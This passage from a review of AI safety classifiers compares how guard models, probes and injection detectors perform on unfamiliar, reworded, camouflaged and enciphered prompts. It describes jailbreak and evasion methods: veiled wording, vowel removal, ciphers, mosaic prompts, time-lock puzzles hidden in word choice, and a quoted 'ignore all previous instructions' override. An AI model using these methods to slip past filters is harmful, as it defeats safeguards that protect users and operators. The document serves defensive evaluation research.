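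| Model the probe reads | AUC, five-fold cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

When the AUC drops from 0.996 to 0.912, the probe scores a harmless prompt higher than an attack in 88 of every 1,000 pairs instead of 4. The gap is larger for the smallest model, whose two AUCs differ by 16.9 points.

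Some datasets come with an official test set, but its prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, so it was no stricter a check. The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on these official test prompts. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, it labelled 99.5% of the official test prompts correctly, but only 79.4% of Mosscap prompts when Mosscap was left out of its training data. Accuracy on another dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, but on a third it hardly changed (97.9% to 96.7%).

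Cross-validation doesn't show which datasets a probe will do poorly on. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, without having trained on any of them, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

The held-out AUC may understate how well each probe ranks prompts, because a different probe scores each held-out dataset. Of the 17 datasets (after Fomin merged two), 11 contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so the pooled AUC mostly compares an attack scored by one probe with a harmless prompt scored by another. If the probes' scores fall in different ranges, the AUC drops even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. The best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, so differences in scale may explain some of the gap.

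The test is too lenient in other ways. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, so holding out only one of them leaves similar prompts in the training data. When Fomin held out both, the probe caught 45% of their prompts, down from 71%. About a tenth of the prompts, all of them harmless, also had exact copies in another dataset. Fomin expects that removing these duplicates would widen the gap.

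### Do the probes recognise the dataset?

A probe could do well in cross-validation by learning where a prompt came from. For example, all the prompts in the Enron email collection are harmless, so a probe that recognises the style of Enron emails can label them correctly without having learned anything about attacks.

The Llama model's activations contain information about a prompt's source. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the source from these activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Its accuracy reached 96.6% on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, that people can interpret more easily.

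It is harder to show that the probes use this information, but the Enron results suggest that the Llama probe does. With Enron in the training data, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron test emails. With Enron held out, nearly all the emails left in the training data contained attacks, and the probe flagged 17.4% of Enron. One would expect this increase if the probe had learned to treat email as a sign of attack.

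Fomin also found the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset and removed them before training the probe. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. If the 16 directions carried only misleading information, accuracy should have risen. Accuracy on single datasets changed much more, rising 21 points for one set of email injections and falling 34 for InjecAgent. Information about the dataset seems to overlap with information about attacks, so one can't be removed cleanly while keeping the other.

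In a probe built on the autoencoder, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights lost more than half their weight when some dataset was left out of the training data. Fomin calls these features shortcuts. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features could replace them, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap either, since it was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts.

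### Holding out attack types

An alternative is to keep the same source and leave out some kinds of attack. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated 5,441 prompts. About 63% of them combine a task template, a short document and an inserted instruction, and the rest are standalone questions, requests and attacks. Akhi put harmless and malicious instructions in the same positions and included harmless uses of words like "ignore", so that neither position nor such words would reveal the label. Akhi then fine-tuned the same encoder that Protect AI's detectors use.

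The detector scored 100% on a random split, but Akhi found that 70.1% of the held-out prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Prompts built from templates have the same openings whether they are harmless or malicious, so for those prompts the overlap alone can't reveal the label, but it shows how repetitive the data are. When the training data excluded three types of attack, accuracy averaged 75.5% over three runs. Labelling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%.

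Neither figure provides much evidence about paraphrase. The excluded types were encoded or scrambled text, instructions split between two variables, and other languages. Based on the results for each category, encoded text accounts for about four-fifths of the errors, and accuracy would have been about 94% without it. The detector caught 88% of the split instructions although it had never trained on any.

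The same test also used new documents and new attack sentences for the types that the detector did know. It caught all 323 of those attacks, so new sentences from the same generator did not reduce its accuracy. But it caught only 22% of the 60 human-written injections in a public test set from the company deepset. Those differ from the synthetic ones in content as well as wording, but they are the study's closest test of free rewording.

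Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining test prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%, whereas using four times as much of the original training data had brought no clear gain. Akhi then tried harmless instructions in encodings absent from the detector's training data. The detector passed 92% of them before training on the 24 examples and only 9% afterwards. It had learned to treat encoded text as an attack because all its encoded training examples were attacks.

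Other detectors' results depended heavily on the test set. Protect AI's v2 model scored 93.6% on Akhi's prompts, well above the detector trained for them, but caught only 37% of deepset's injections. deepset's own detector caught 98% of those injections but wrongly flagged 332 of Akhi's 418 harmless prompts.

### Guard models on newly written prompts

If the training data are secret or the model is already trained, a tester can't hold out data but can write new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts present a harmful aim as business, research or fiction.

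Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate guard on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concludes that it generalises best.

Accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which differs between the two sets. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that passes nearly everything would therefore score much lower on the new set, even if it were no worse at detecting harm. The share of harmful prompts each guard caught can be calculated from the published totals to within a few points.

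| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

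Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite model were worse at classifying the unfamiliar prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its drop comes almost entirely from a change in the proportion of harmful prompts.

The 3.2 Granite model's small gap is weak evidence that it is a good guard, because a guard that labeled prompts at random would have no gap in its catch rate. The model caught half of the harmful prompts and failed to pass a third of the harmless ones. Young reports that it allowed only 12.5% of the harmful prompts, so for more than a third of them it apparently gave no label that the scoring program could read. In 11% of all its responses, it answered the prompt instead of judging it.

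The error rates for each category, combined across guards, differ widely:

| Category | Prompts | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| New: business framing | 28 | 96.8% |
| New: borderline cases | 10 | 88.9% |
| New: multi-step scenarios | 10 | 84.4% |
| New: social engineering | 10 | 84.4% |
| New: research framing | 47 | 76.6% |
| Public: jailbreaks collected online | 401 | 56.9% |
| Public: JailbreakBench categories | 100 | 8.9–27.8% |

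The guards misclassified more than half of the jailbreaks from the internet, so public prompts aren't always easy. The blunt requests in JailbreakBench were the easiest.

Ten of the new prompts are direct overrides, such as an order to ignore a shop's return policy. The paper gives no error rate for them, but they were probably among the easier ones. The nine guards with published results made about 830 errors on all the new prompts, and the five new categories in the table account for roughly 800 errors. If both totals cover the same guards, the overrides caused few errors. That would fit the results from security log classification, where a literal override never fooled gpt-4o-mini.

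Some overrides still worked. One jailbreak prompt told the model to ignore all previous instructions and become an unrestricted character. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard responded in character and wrote that it had no restrictions, instead of giving a label. It produced an answer instead of a label in 13.6% of its responses. Whether such a prompt gets through depends on how the operator's software handles output it can't parse.

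With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error for each model's accuracy on them is about 8 points either way. That is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop, but Granite's 6.5-point drop is within it. The margin accounts only for chance. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, and 145 prompts written by someone else might give quite different results.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The study counts borderline cases as harmful, including "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" This is a sensible safety question, and many operators would want a guard to pass it. The two annotators largely agreed on such labels, but they may still have applied a stricter policy than the guard's makers intended.

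Young suspects that the guards' training data included the public prompts, but says this can't be proven. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in framing and subject, and a set of new prompts in the old blunt style would have helped to separate these effects. Framing alone can produce a drop of this size. When Karne softened the wording of harmful requests but kept the intent, the same Qwen3Guard model flagged 40% of them, down from 99%.

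### Detection at a 5% false-alarm rate

Comparing catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate avoids the problem that test sets contain different proportions of attacks and harmless prompts. Akinrele and Gowda trained detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset's injection set. They tested the detectors on 149 other prompts from those sources and on three unfamiliar sets. The first combines HarmBench with ordinary instructions, the second combines injections with the harmless lookalikes in NotInject, and the third contains injections and harmless prompts from the company Qualifire.

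| Attacks caught at 5% false alarms | Familiar sources | HarmBench and instructions | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (encoder) | 95.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| DeBERTa (encoder) | 94.5% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| Word weights | 62.5% | 27.8% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
| Protect AI v2, not retrained | 27.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 33.3% |

RoBERTa missed about one attack in 23 from the familiar sources and more than two in three from Qualifire. Each figure comes from the curve for its own test set, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for each set. The drop therefore means that RoBERTa's scores separated attacks from benign prompts less well on Qualifire. An operator who kept the old threshold could also have a problem with false alarms.

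Accuracy on the familiar sources probably overstates how well the detectors work. Judging by the sizes of the three datasets, AdvBench must have supplied about half of the attacks or more. Akinrele and Gowda removed exact duplicates, but the random split could still put AdvBench's many near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. The familiar test set also has only 40 harmless prompts, so a 5% false-alarm rate amounts to two false alarms. Averaging over three random splits makes the estimate somewhat more reliable.

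Bigger models did not always do better on unfamiliar prompts. On the set with the NotInject lookalikes, a list of word weights caught more attacks than RoBERTa. DeBERTa's average there was higher still, but its results varied so much between the three splits (a standard deviation of 37 points) that the average means little. All these detectors were trained on very little data, and larger training sets might narrow the gap.

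Protect AI's model had the lowest catch rate on the familiar sources and the highest on Qualifire. The company designed it to detect injections, not harmful requests, so most of AdvBench is outside its task. Its low score on the familiar sources is therefore not evidence that it generalises badly.

### A detector that kept its recall

A detector can still do well on attacks it hasn't trained on. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) present AdvGuard, which detects attempts to steal an application's system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). In one test, they left each family of attacks out of the training data in turn and tested the detector on that family. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks and raised no false alarms.

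AdvGuard first uses an encoder to score each message by itself. It also compares each message with the earlier ones in the session and links it to the most similar one if they are similar enough. Someone who keeps asking for the same secret in different words builds up a large cluster of linked messages. Once a cluster has 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its links are unusually strong. If they are, a small neural network classifies the cluster as an attack or not, using only the pattern and strength of the links and not the text of the messages.

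That design probably explains the result. The attack families differ in wording, but they all involve sending many related messages, so a detector trained on some families has already been trained on the cue that identifies the others. Repeated rewording helps an attacker get past an ordinary classifier, but it also adds to the cluster of related messages that this detector uses to identify an attack.

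On its own, the encoder that reads single messages caught only 69% of the attacks in three tests with ordinary conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 2% to 18%. The full system caught every attack in those tests. But an attacker who gets the system prompt in a few messages never builds a cluster, and the study excludes attackers who spread messages across several accounts.

The 99.98% also needs caution. In the paper's main tests, which mixed attacks with unrelated harmless prompts, the full system's recall ranged from 91% to 100%. Unseen families are unlikely to be easier to catch, so the held-out test was probably easier in some other way.

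### Which drops can be compared

AUC, accuracy and catch rate measure different things, so an 8-point drop in one can matter more than a 20-point drop in another. Fomin's Llama probe lost only 8.4 points of AUC on held-out datasets, but at a 3% false-alarm rate it caught 60% of indirect injections and 56% of jailbreaks, which most operators would consider poor. Accuracy also depends on the mix of prompts, as the Llama Guard figures show. It is safest to compare detectors that were evaluated on the same test.

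| Test | Result on familiar or original prompts | Result on unfamiliar or reworded prompts | What changed | What the result can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin, Llama probe | AUC 0.996 | AUC 0.912 | Source, and with it topic, format and wording | The other three models in that study |
| Akhi, DeBERTa detector | 100% accuracy | 75.5% accuracy | Attack type (mainly encoded text), documents and share of attacks | The 66.0% from labelling everything malicious, and other detectors on the held-out prompts |
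| Young, Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% accuracy | 33.8% accuracy | Author, framing, subject and share of harmful prompts | Other guards in that study, preferably by harmful prompts caught |
| Young, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% accuracy | 49.7% accuracy | The same as for Qwen3Guard | The same as for Qwen3Guard |
| Akinrele and Gowda, RoBERTa | 95.7% caught at 5% false alarms | 30.8% to 58.3% caught | Source, kind of attack and harmless prompts | Other detectors trained in that study, on the same test set |
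| Nayan and colleagues, AdvGuard | No matching figure | 99.98% caught | Attack family | No other row, because it judges whole sessions |
| Biswas, Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 41% caught | 1% caught | Wording, though some instructions also became weaker | Protect AI's detector on the same injections |

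## Why paraphrase is harder to catch than a disguised keyword

In Biswas's test, rewording injections cut the share that Prompt Guard 2 caught from 41% to 1%. An attacker could also keep the wording and disguise the telltale words by misspelling them or putting spaces between their letters. Rewording and disguise give a classifier different tasks. The film forum's spoiler filter, for example, looks for the word "killer". That word is still present in "k i l l e r", so the filter has to recover it. "Who turns out to have done it in the last scene?" never contained the word, so the filter has to recognise the request without it.

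There are four reasons to expect rewording to be the harder problem, though some are stronger than others. Normalising a text can undo many spelling tricks, but meaning has no agreed standard form. A finite word list can't cover what seems to be an unlimited number of rewordings. Reworded attacks resemble legitimate questions, so a classifier set to catch more attacks also blocks more harmless users. Intent may also depend on facts that aren't in the text.

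### Undoing a disguise

A normaliser is a program that converts variant spellings to one standard form. It might delete invisible characters, replace a Cyrillic letter with the Latin letter it resembles, or remove the spaces between single letters. If it turns every disguised "killer" back into "killer", the filter needs only one entry for that word.

Cleaning the text first works well against some tricks. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested it on AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Invisible characters made one detector mislabel human writing as machine-written 98.5% of the time, and removing them cut the rate to 1.0%. Cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly, but it did nothing for texts in which an attack had replaced whole words.

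*Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, is closer to an input classifier. Six spelling tricks lowered its average score across categories from 0.496 to 0.405, a loss of about 9 points. Normalising the text recovered 6.9 of those points and reduced the share of labels that changed from 8.7% to 3.0%. Its developers warn that they were reversing tricks they had applied themselves, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who invents new ones.

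A normaliser also needs the right list of characters to replace. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), another study of an AI-text detector, added a lookup table because NFKC, the usual Unicode standard form, had no effect on look-alike letters. A longer table isn't necessarily better. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Unicode's full list of look-alikes removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, while a hand-picked table of 47 pairs removed 61.8%. But the full list raised false accusations against human writers for four of nine detectors, and the short table raised them for none.

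Some ways of disguising a keyword destroy information. For example, removing the vowels turns "bread", "bird", "board" and "beard" into "brd", and a program can work out which word the writer meant only from the context.

There is no equivalent of a normaliser for meaning. It would have to give two messages the same standard form exactly when they ask for the same thing. That is impossible if "the same thing" includes approximately the same thing, as it does for linguists. "How do I bake rye bread?" is close to "How do people bake rye bread?", which is close to "How do people make bread?", which is close to "Where does bread come from?" If each neighbouring pair had to share a standard form, the first and last questions would share one too, although they need quite different answers.

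Theorists have the same difficulty with images. According to *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Greg Gluch, researchers looked for a crisp definition of when an altered picture still shows "the same object" and found none. One way around this is to let the classifier answer "I don't know" when two rules that both fit all the training examples disagree about a new input. The guarantee for this method assumes that the correct labels follow some rule in a family chosen in advance, which nobody can promise for harmful requests.

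A classifier can work without a standard form, however, as long as its score stays on the right side of the threshold when the wording changes. Training can make this more likely without anyone having to define meaning.

### How many versions there are

The number of possible rewordings is weak evidence that paraphrase is harder to catch than a disguised keyword. If each letter of "killer" can be written three ways, the word has 3⁶ = 729 spellings. If a sentence has ten places where any of four phrases would do, it has 4¹⁰, or about a million, versions. Both numbers are finite, as is the number of all texts short enough for a classifier to read. The number of spellings hardly matters, because one short rule reduces all 729 to the same word.

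A million rewordings defeat a word list because somebody would have to think of the phrases. A learned classifier may still catch them, since it can score sentences that nobody listed. WildGuard still flagged about half of Karne's indirectly worded requests. That is a poor catch rate for a safety system, but a keyword filter would probably have done much worse on requests worded to avoid blunt terms.

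### Guard models tested on both

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested both kinds of change on the same classifiers. The classifiers were 13 guard models and two versions of a general-purpose model prompted to act as one. The researchers altered 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts with five kinds of typo, six kinds of keyword camouflage (such as inserting spaces or removing vowels) and three ciphers.

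For each unsafe prompt, they also wrote one veiled version, which implies the request through euphemism, metaphor or ambiguity. They did this by hand because the automatic methods they tried often changed the meaning.

| Unsafe prompts missed | Unaltered | Best of five typos | One camouflage (average of six) | Best of six camouflages | One veiled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 9% | 32% | 32% |
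| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 50% | 28% | 65% | 50% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 47% | 31% | 64% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 39% | 64% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 5% | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Mean of all 15 models | 7% | 31% | 18% | 42% | 30% |

The "best" columns count a prompt as missed if any of its versions got through. (For Llama Guard 3 8B under the best camouflage, the paper's text gives 30%, but its table gives 32%.)

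With one attempt per prompt, veiled wording got past Llama Guard 3 8B 32% of the time, compared with 9% on average for camouflage. Veiled wording also did better than the average camouflage against each of the other 14 models. Camouflage appears to do as well or better in the best-camouflage column, but that column allows the attacker six attempts per prompt, while the veiled column allows one.

Removing the vowels was the most effective camouflage, with an average miss rate of 28%, almost as high as for veiled wording. It is also one of the hardest to reverse. An operator could, however, strip out inserted spaces and full stops before the prompt reaches the classifier. Bassani and Sanchez did not do this, so their results probably overstate the danger from those tricks.

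Each figure in the table rests on 100 prompts, so small differences mean little. The 95% confidence interval for a miss rate of 32% runs from about 24% to 42%. The original prompts are also blunt, and the researchers didn't check whether a protected model would have answered the altered versions.

The study also includes 84 jailbreak templates from online forums, each of which wraps a request in a longer text. Llama Guard 3 8B missed an average of 10% of the unsafe prompts in these templates, but each of the 100 prompts got past it in at least one template. This is expected, because 84 independent attempts with a 10% chance each would succeed at least once 99.99% of the time. Nine of the 15 models missed every prompt at least once.

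The other six models missed at most 8% of the prompts even with the best template, but this result may depend on familiar wording. Bassani and Sanchez suspected that some models had been trained on a published jailbreak that sets the request inside layers of fiction, so they reworded it while keeping its logic. With the best of five fictional settings, the four Granite Guardian models missed 0% to 2% of prompts in the original template and 29% to 98% in the rewritten one. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose from 15% to 68%, while Llama Guard 2's fell from 90% to 81%.

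### Harmless neighbours

The Granite models look almost immune to camouflage, partly because they flag odd spelling itself. When symbols replaced letters, they flagged nearly all of the unsafe prompts, but also 92% to 99% of the safe ones. When the vowels were missing, they flagged 41% to 91% of the safe prompts.

Some of their resistance was of a different kind. When spaces separated the letters, three of the four missed at most 2% of the unsafe prompts and flagged at most 4% of the safe ones, so they must have recognised the words, or enough of the rest of the sentence to judge it.

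Blocking odd spelling does little harm if honest users seldom write that way. Few people replace letters with symbols for innocent reasons, but everybody makes typos. With one typo in each keyword, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged 40% to 62% of the safe prompts, and the other Granite models flagged 7% to 27%. An operator who used one of these models could block people who type badly or write in a second language.

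A natural-sounding rewording has no odd feature for a filter to flag. Suppose the film forum adds "turns out" and "last scene" to its list. The filter now blocks "Who turns out to have done it in the last scene?" but also "Who turns out to have composed the music for the last scene?" Learned classifiers have a similar problem. In Karne's test, allowing more false alarms still left many softened requests undetected, and in real traffic harmless users would trigger nearly all the extra alarms.

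Harmless prompts can also contain attack vocabulary, as the false alarms on NotInject showed, so the difference is one of degree. Bassani and Sanchez's data can't measure that difference directly because they wrote no veiled versions of the safe prompts. The Granite models missed only 3% to 9% of the veiled unsafe prompts, and it would be useful to know how many indirectly worded harmless questions they flag.

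### Surface changes that beat paraphrase

A cipher is a surface change, because it alters only how the words of a request are written, but it can be harder to catch than a change of wording. With the most effective of three ciphers for each prompt, 12 of the 15 models missed all 100 unsafe prompts, and the most resistant model missed 43%. The highest miss rate for veiled wording was 51%.

A normaliser could in principle handle a well-known cipher, since a program can reverse it exactly. But it has to try the right cipher, and an attacker can choose one the operator didn't anticipate. Blocking anything that looks encoded is simpler. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every prompt in two of the ciphers, safe or unsafe. That may be acceptable for a shop's chatbot, but not for a programming assistant whose users often paste in encoded data.

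Llama Guard 3 8B probably deciphered some of the prompts written in one letter-substitution cipher, since it flagged 26 of the unsafe ones and only 3 of the safe ones. Bassani and Sanchez's conclusion that guard models can't understand enciphered text is therefore slightly too strong.

Meaningless additions can also be more effective than euphemism. One extra token, chosen by an automated search, got unsafe prompts past the guard models 44.5% of the time on average. The search used the guard model's gradients, which an outside attacker can't normally obtain for a private classifier.

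A model that counts words can score higher than a transformer at detecting attacks. Akinrele and Gowda tested a word-weight model on a set that mixes injections with NotInject's harmless lookalikes. Its macro-F1 (F1 averaged over attacks and harmless prompts) was 0.81, compared with 0.73 for DeBERTa and 0.64 for RoBERTa. But DeBERTa caught more of the same attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and on the broader HarmBench set its macro-F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.50 for the word-weight model.

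Mild rewording may not get past a comparison with known attacks. In the synonym test in *GuardrailAgent*, only 16.1% of the jailbreak prompts got past it after up to 20 rounds of substitutions.

Whether an operator can recognise or reverse a change without affecting ordinary users is a more useful distinction than surface versus meaning. Operators can do this for many spelling tricks and familiar ciphers, but it is much harder for a request that reads like a normal question.

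### Intent outside the text

"How do I open a suitcase without the key?" could come from the suitcase's owner or from a thief. A classifier that reads only the question gives both the same score. If 2% of the people who ask are thieves, it can either let everyone through or block 49 owners for each thief it stops. Better language understanding wouldn't help, because the question doesn't show who owns the suitcase.

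A message with a listed word can be as ambiguous as a paraphrased one, but disguising the word is some evidence that the writer expected a filter to block it, and ordinary wording doesn't provide that evidence.

A user can also split a request into harmless pieces, as with the two questions about ciabatta. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. On the film forum, someone might ask in separate conversations who inherits the house, which characters are left-handed and who stayed home during the storm. None of these questions asks for the ending, but a person who knows that the killer fits all three descriptions can work it out. They write the forbidden text as

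w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where the e's are permitted answers and S is the structure that combines them, which the user supplies.

The method works only for people who already know the structure, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who doesn't know how the film's clues fit together gains little from three facts about its characters. An operator who compares messages across a session, as AdvGuard does, may also notice the pattern, unless the user spreads the questions over several accounts.

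### Judging meaning with a filter

Glukhov and colleagues also ask whether any filter could judge meaning reliably. They distinguish semantic filtering, which blocks a text for its meaning, from syntactic filtering, which checks it for a pattern, and offer two theoretical arguments against semantic filtering.

One argument applies Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, to prompts that contain programs. The theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose the forum bans programs that print a film's ending, and a user submits one that first runs some other program and then prints the ending. The submitted program breaks the rule only if the other program eventually finishes, and no procedure can decide that for every program.

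Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't technically apply to real prompts and computers, which are finite, but they point out that judging what a program will do is also hard in practice. Even in theory, the theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter can still block every program it can't verify, though it will then block some harmless ones too.

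Their other theorem does cover texts of limited length, but it applies to a model's outputs and not to its inputs. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The filter has no information about which code the user has in mind.
- A coded text counts as forbidden if its recipient can decode it.

Some code turns the forbidden sentence "The butler did it" into the permitted sentence "The bread is in the oven". The user might be using that code, so the filter has to forbid the sentence about bread too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted sentence, so the filter has to forbid either everything or nothing.

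That conclusion depends on forbidding any text that might carry a forbidden message in a code somebody has agreed on. An operator who wants to keep most visitors from reading spoilers has no reason to be that strict. The user also has to tell the model which code to use, normally in a prompt that an input classifier can check. Glukhov and colleagues say the strict result doesn't hold for a filter that considers inputs and outputs together. They accept that learned filters make attacks harder, and recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem, with measures such as access controls. The published version, *Position* (2024), presents the results as limits on verifying outputs and on identifying threats made of several parts.

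### Filters weaker than the model they protect

A theorem about input filters came from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a known, large number of steps to solve. The standard puzzle gives the solver two numbers, r and n, and asks for the result of squaring r again and again, t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

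r → r² → r⁴ → … → r^(2ᵗ) mod n

The person who made n by multiplying two primes, p and q, can take a shortcut by computing e = 2ᵗ mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then the answer, rᵉ mod n. With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, e is 1024 mod 60 = 4 and the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a far larger t.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a message so that the puzzle's solution is the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted message in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. Language models normally use random numbers to help choose each word, and the attacker replaces those numbers with the hidden material. The resulting prompt might read as an ordinary question about bread. The protected model recovers the puzzle and the encrypted message from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the message and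 obeys it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem assumes that:

- time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe
- the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights
- innocent users send a wide variety of prompts, which the filter has to let through
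- someone has built the model to look for hidden puzzles and obey what they contain.

The last assumption matters most for practice. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't show that "an arbitrary deployed LLM" is already open to jailbreaking, because the proof builds a new, malicious model around the original. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this model's behaviour may be contrived. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), argues that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a fair response to a regulator who wants a guarantee without inspecting any weights, but a company choosing a filter for its own, ordinarily trained chatbot doesn't need a guarantee that covers every possible model.

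The speed assumption is realistic, since most guard models are much smaller than the models they protect. But the theorem leaves open whether a filter as powerful as the model would work, and it doesn't cover probes, which read the model's activations. Other versions of the proof cover slower and stronger filters, but only when the model and the attacker share a secret key or the model publishes a key for attackers to use. Another theorem extends the result to filters that rewrite prompts, if the hidden message can survive the permitted edits.

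The formal theorem shows that no filter much faster than the model can come with a guarantee that holds whatever model it protects. A filter could still stop most attacks on a particular model. Popular accounts have overstated the results. For example, Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that they should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

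Ball and colleagues also tested 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them in plain text and between 66% and 88% in five encodings. ShieldGemma 2B let through 79% in plain text and between 78% and 92% when encoded. The experiment used ordinary encodings and ciphers, not time-lock puzzles, so it adds to the evidence about disguised text.

Neither paper proves anything about paraphrase itself. A paraphrased request stays readable, and a person can usually recognise it without a key or a long computation. So the theorems don't explain why guard models miss so many reworded requests, and they don't limit how many of those misses better training could prevent.

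## Defences against paraphrase and redirection, and their costs

The most direct defence against paraphrase is to train a classifier to give every wording of a text the same score. Other defences change the classifier's input or add another check after it. Nearly all of these defences increase false alarms, delay or computing, and their test results depend heavily on whether the testers designed their attacks with the defence in mind.

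### Training for consistent scores

After measuring label flips in six guard models, Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned the same models to reduce them. The method needs no human labels. The guard scores a response and its rewordings, and training pulls all of these scores towards a single target t:

loss = (1/n) × (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the guard's scores for the n versions, from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

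The choice of training target matters because a few high scores can pull up the mean. Suppose five versions of an insult get safety scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.51, so a guard trained towards it would learn to pass all five, even though it had been catching three of them. In Pinneri and Louizos's tests, training towards the mean generally pushed scores upwards. Flip rates fell sharply, but partly because the guards now labelled nearly everything safe. Accuracy fell by about 1% on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses with human safety labels. Training towards the median lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

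Their "skew-aware" target works in three steps:

1. Convert each score to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores that are bunched near 0 or 1.
2. Find the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ of these values and compute the skew, (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁). It is positive when a few versions score much higher than the rest.
3. Set the target at the 25th percentile if the skew is clearly positive, at the 75th if it is clearly negative, and at the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric.

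For the insult, the quartiles are the log-odds of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.90, and the skew is about 0.45. The target is therefore the 25th percentile, 0.20, and the guard learns to block all five versions.

| Guard model | Average flip rate, before | Average flip rate, after | BeaverTails accuracy, before | BeaverTails accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
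| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

As before, these averages depend mostly on the few dozen responses that the guards didn't score as confidently safe. In the confidently unsafe band, which would matter most to an attacker, the mean flip rate fell after training from about 50% to 10% for the three larger models and from 55% to 7% for the smaller ones. But training also moves scores between bands, so the figures from before and after training describe different sets of responses.

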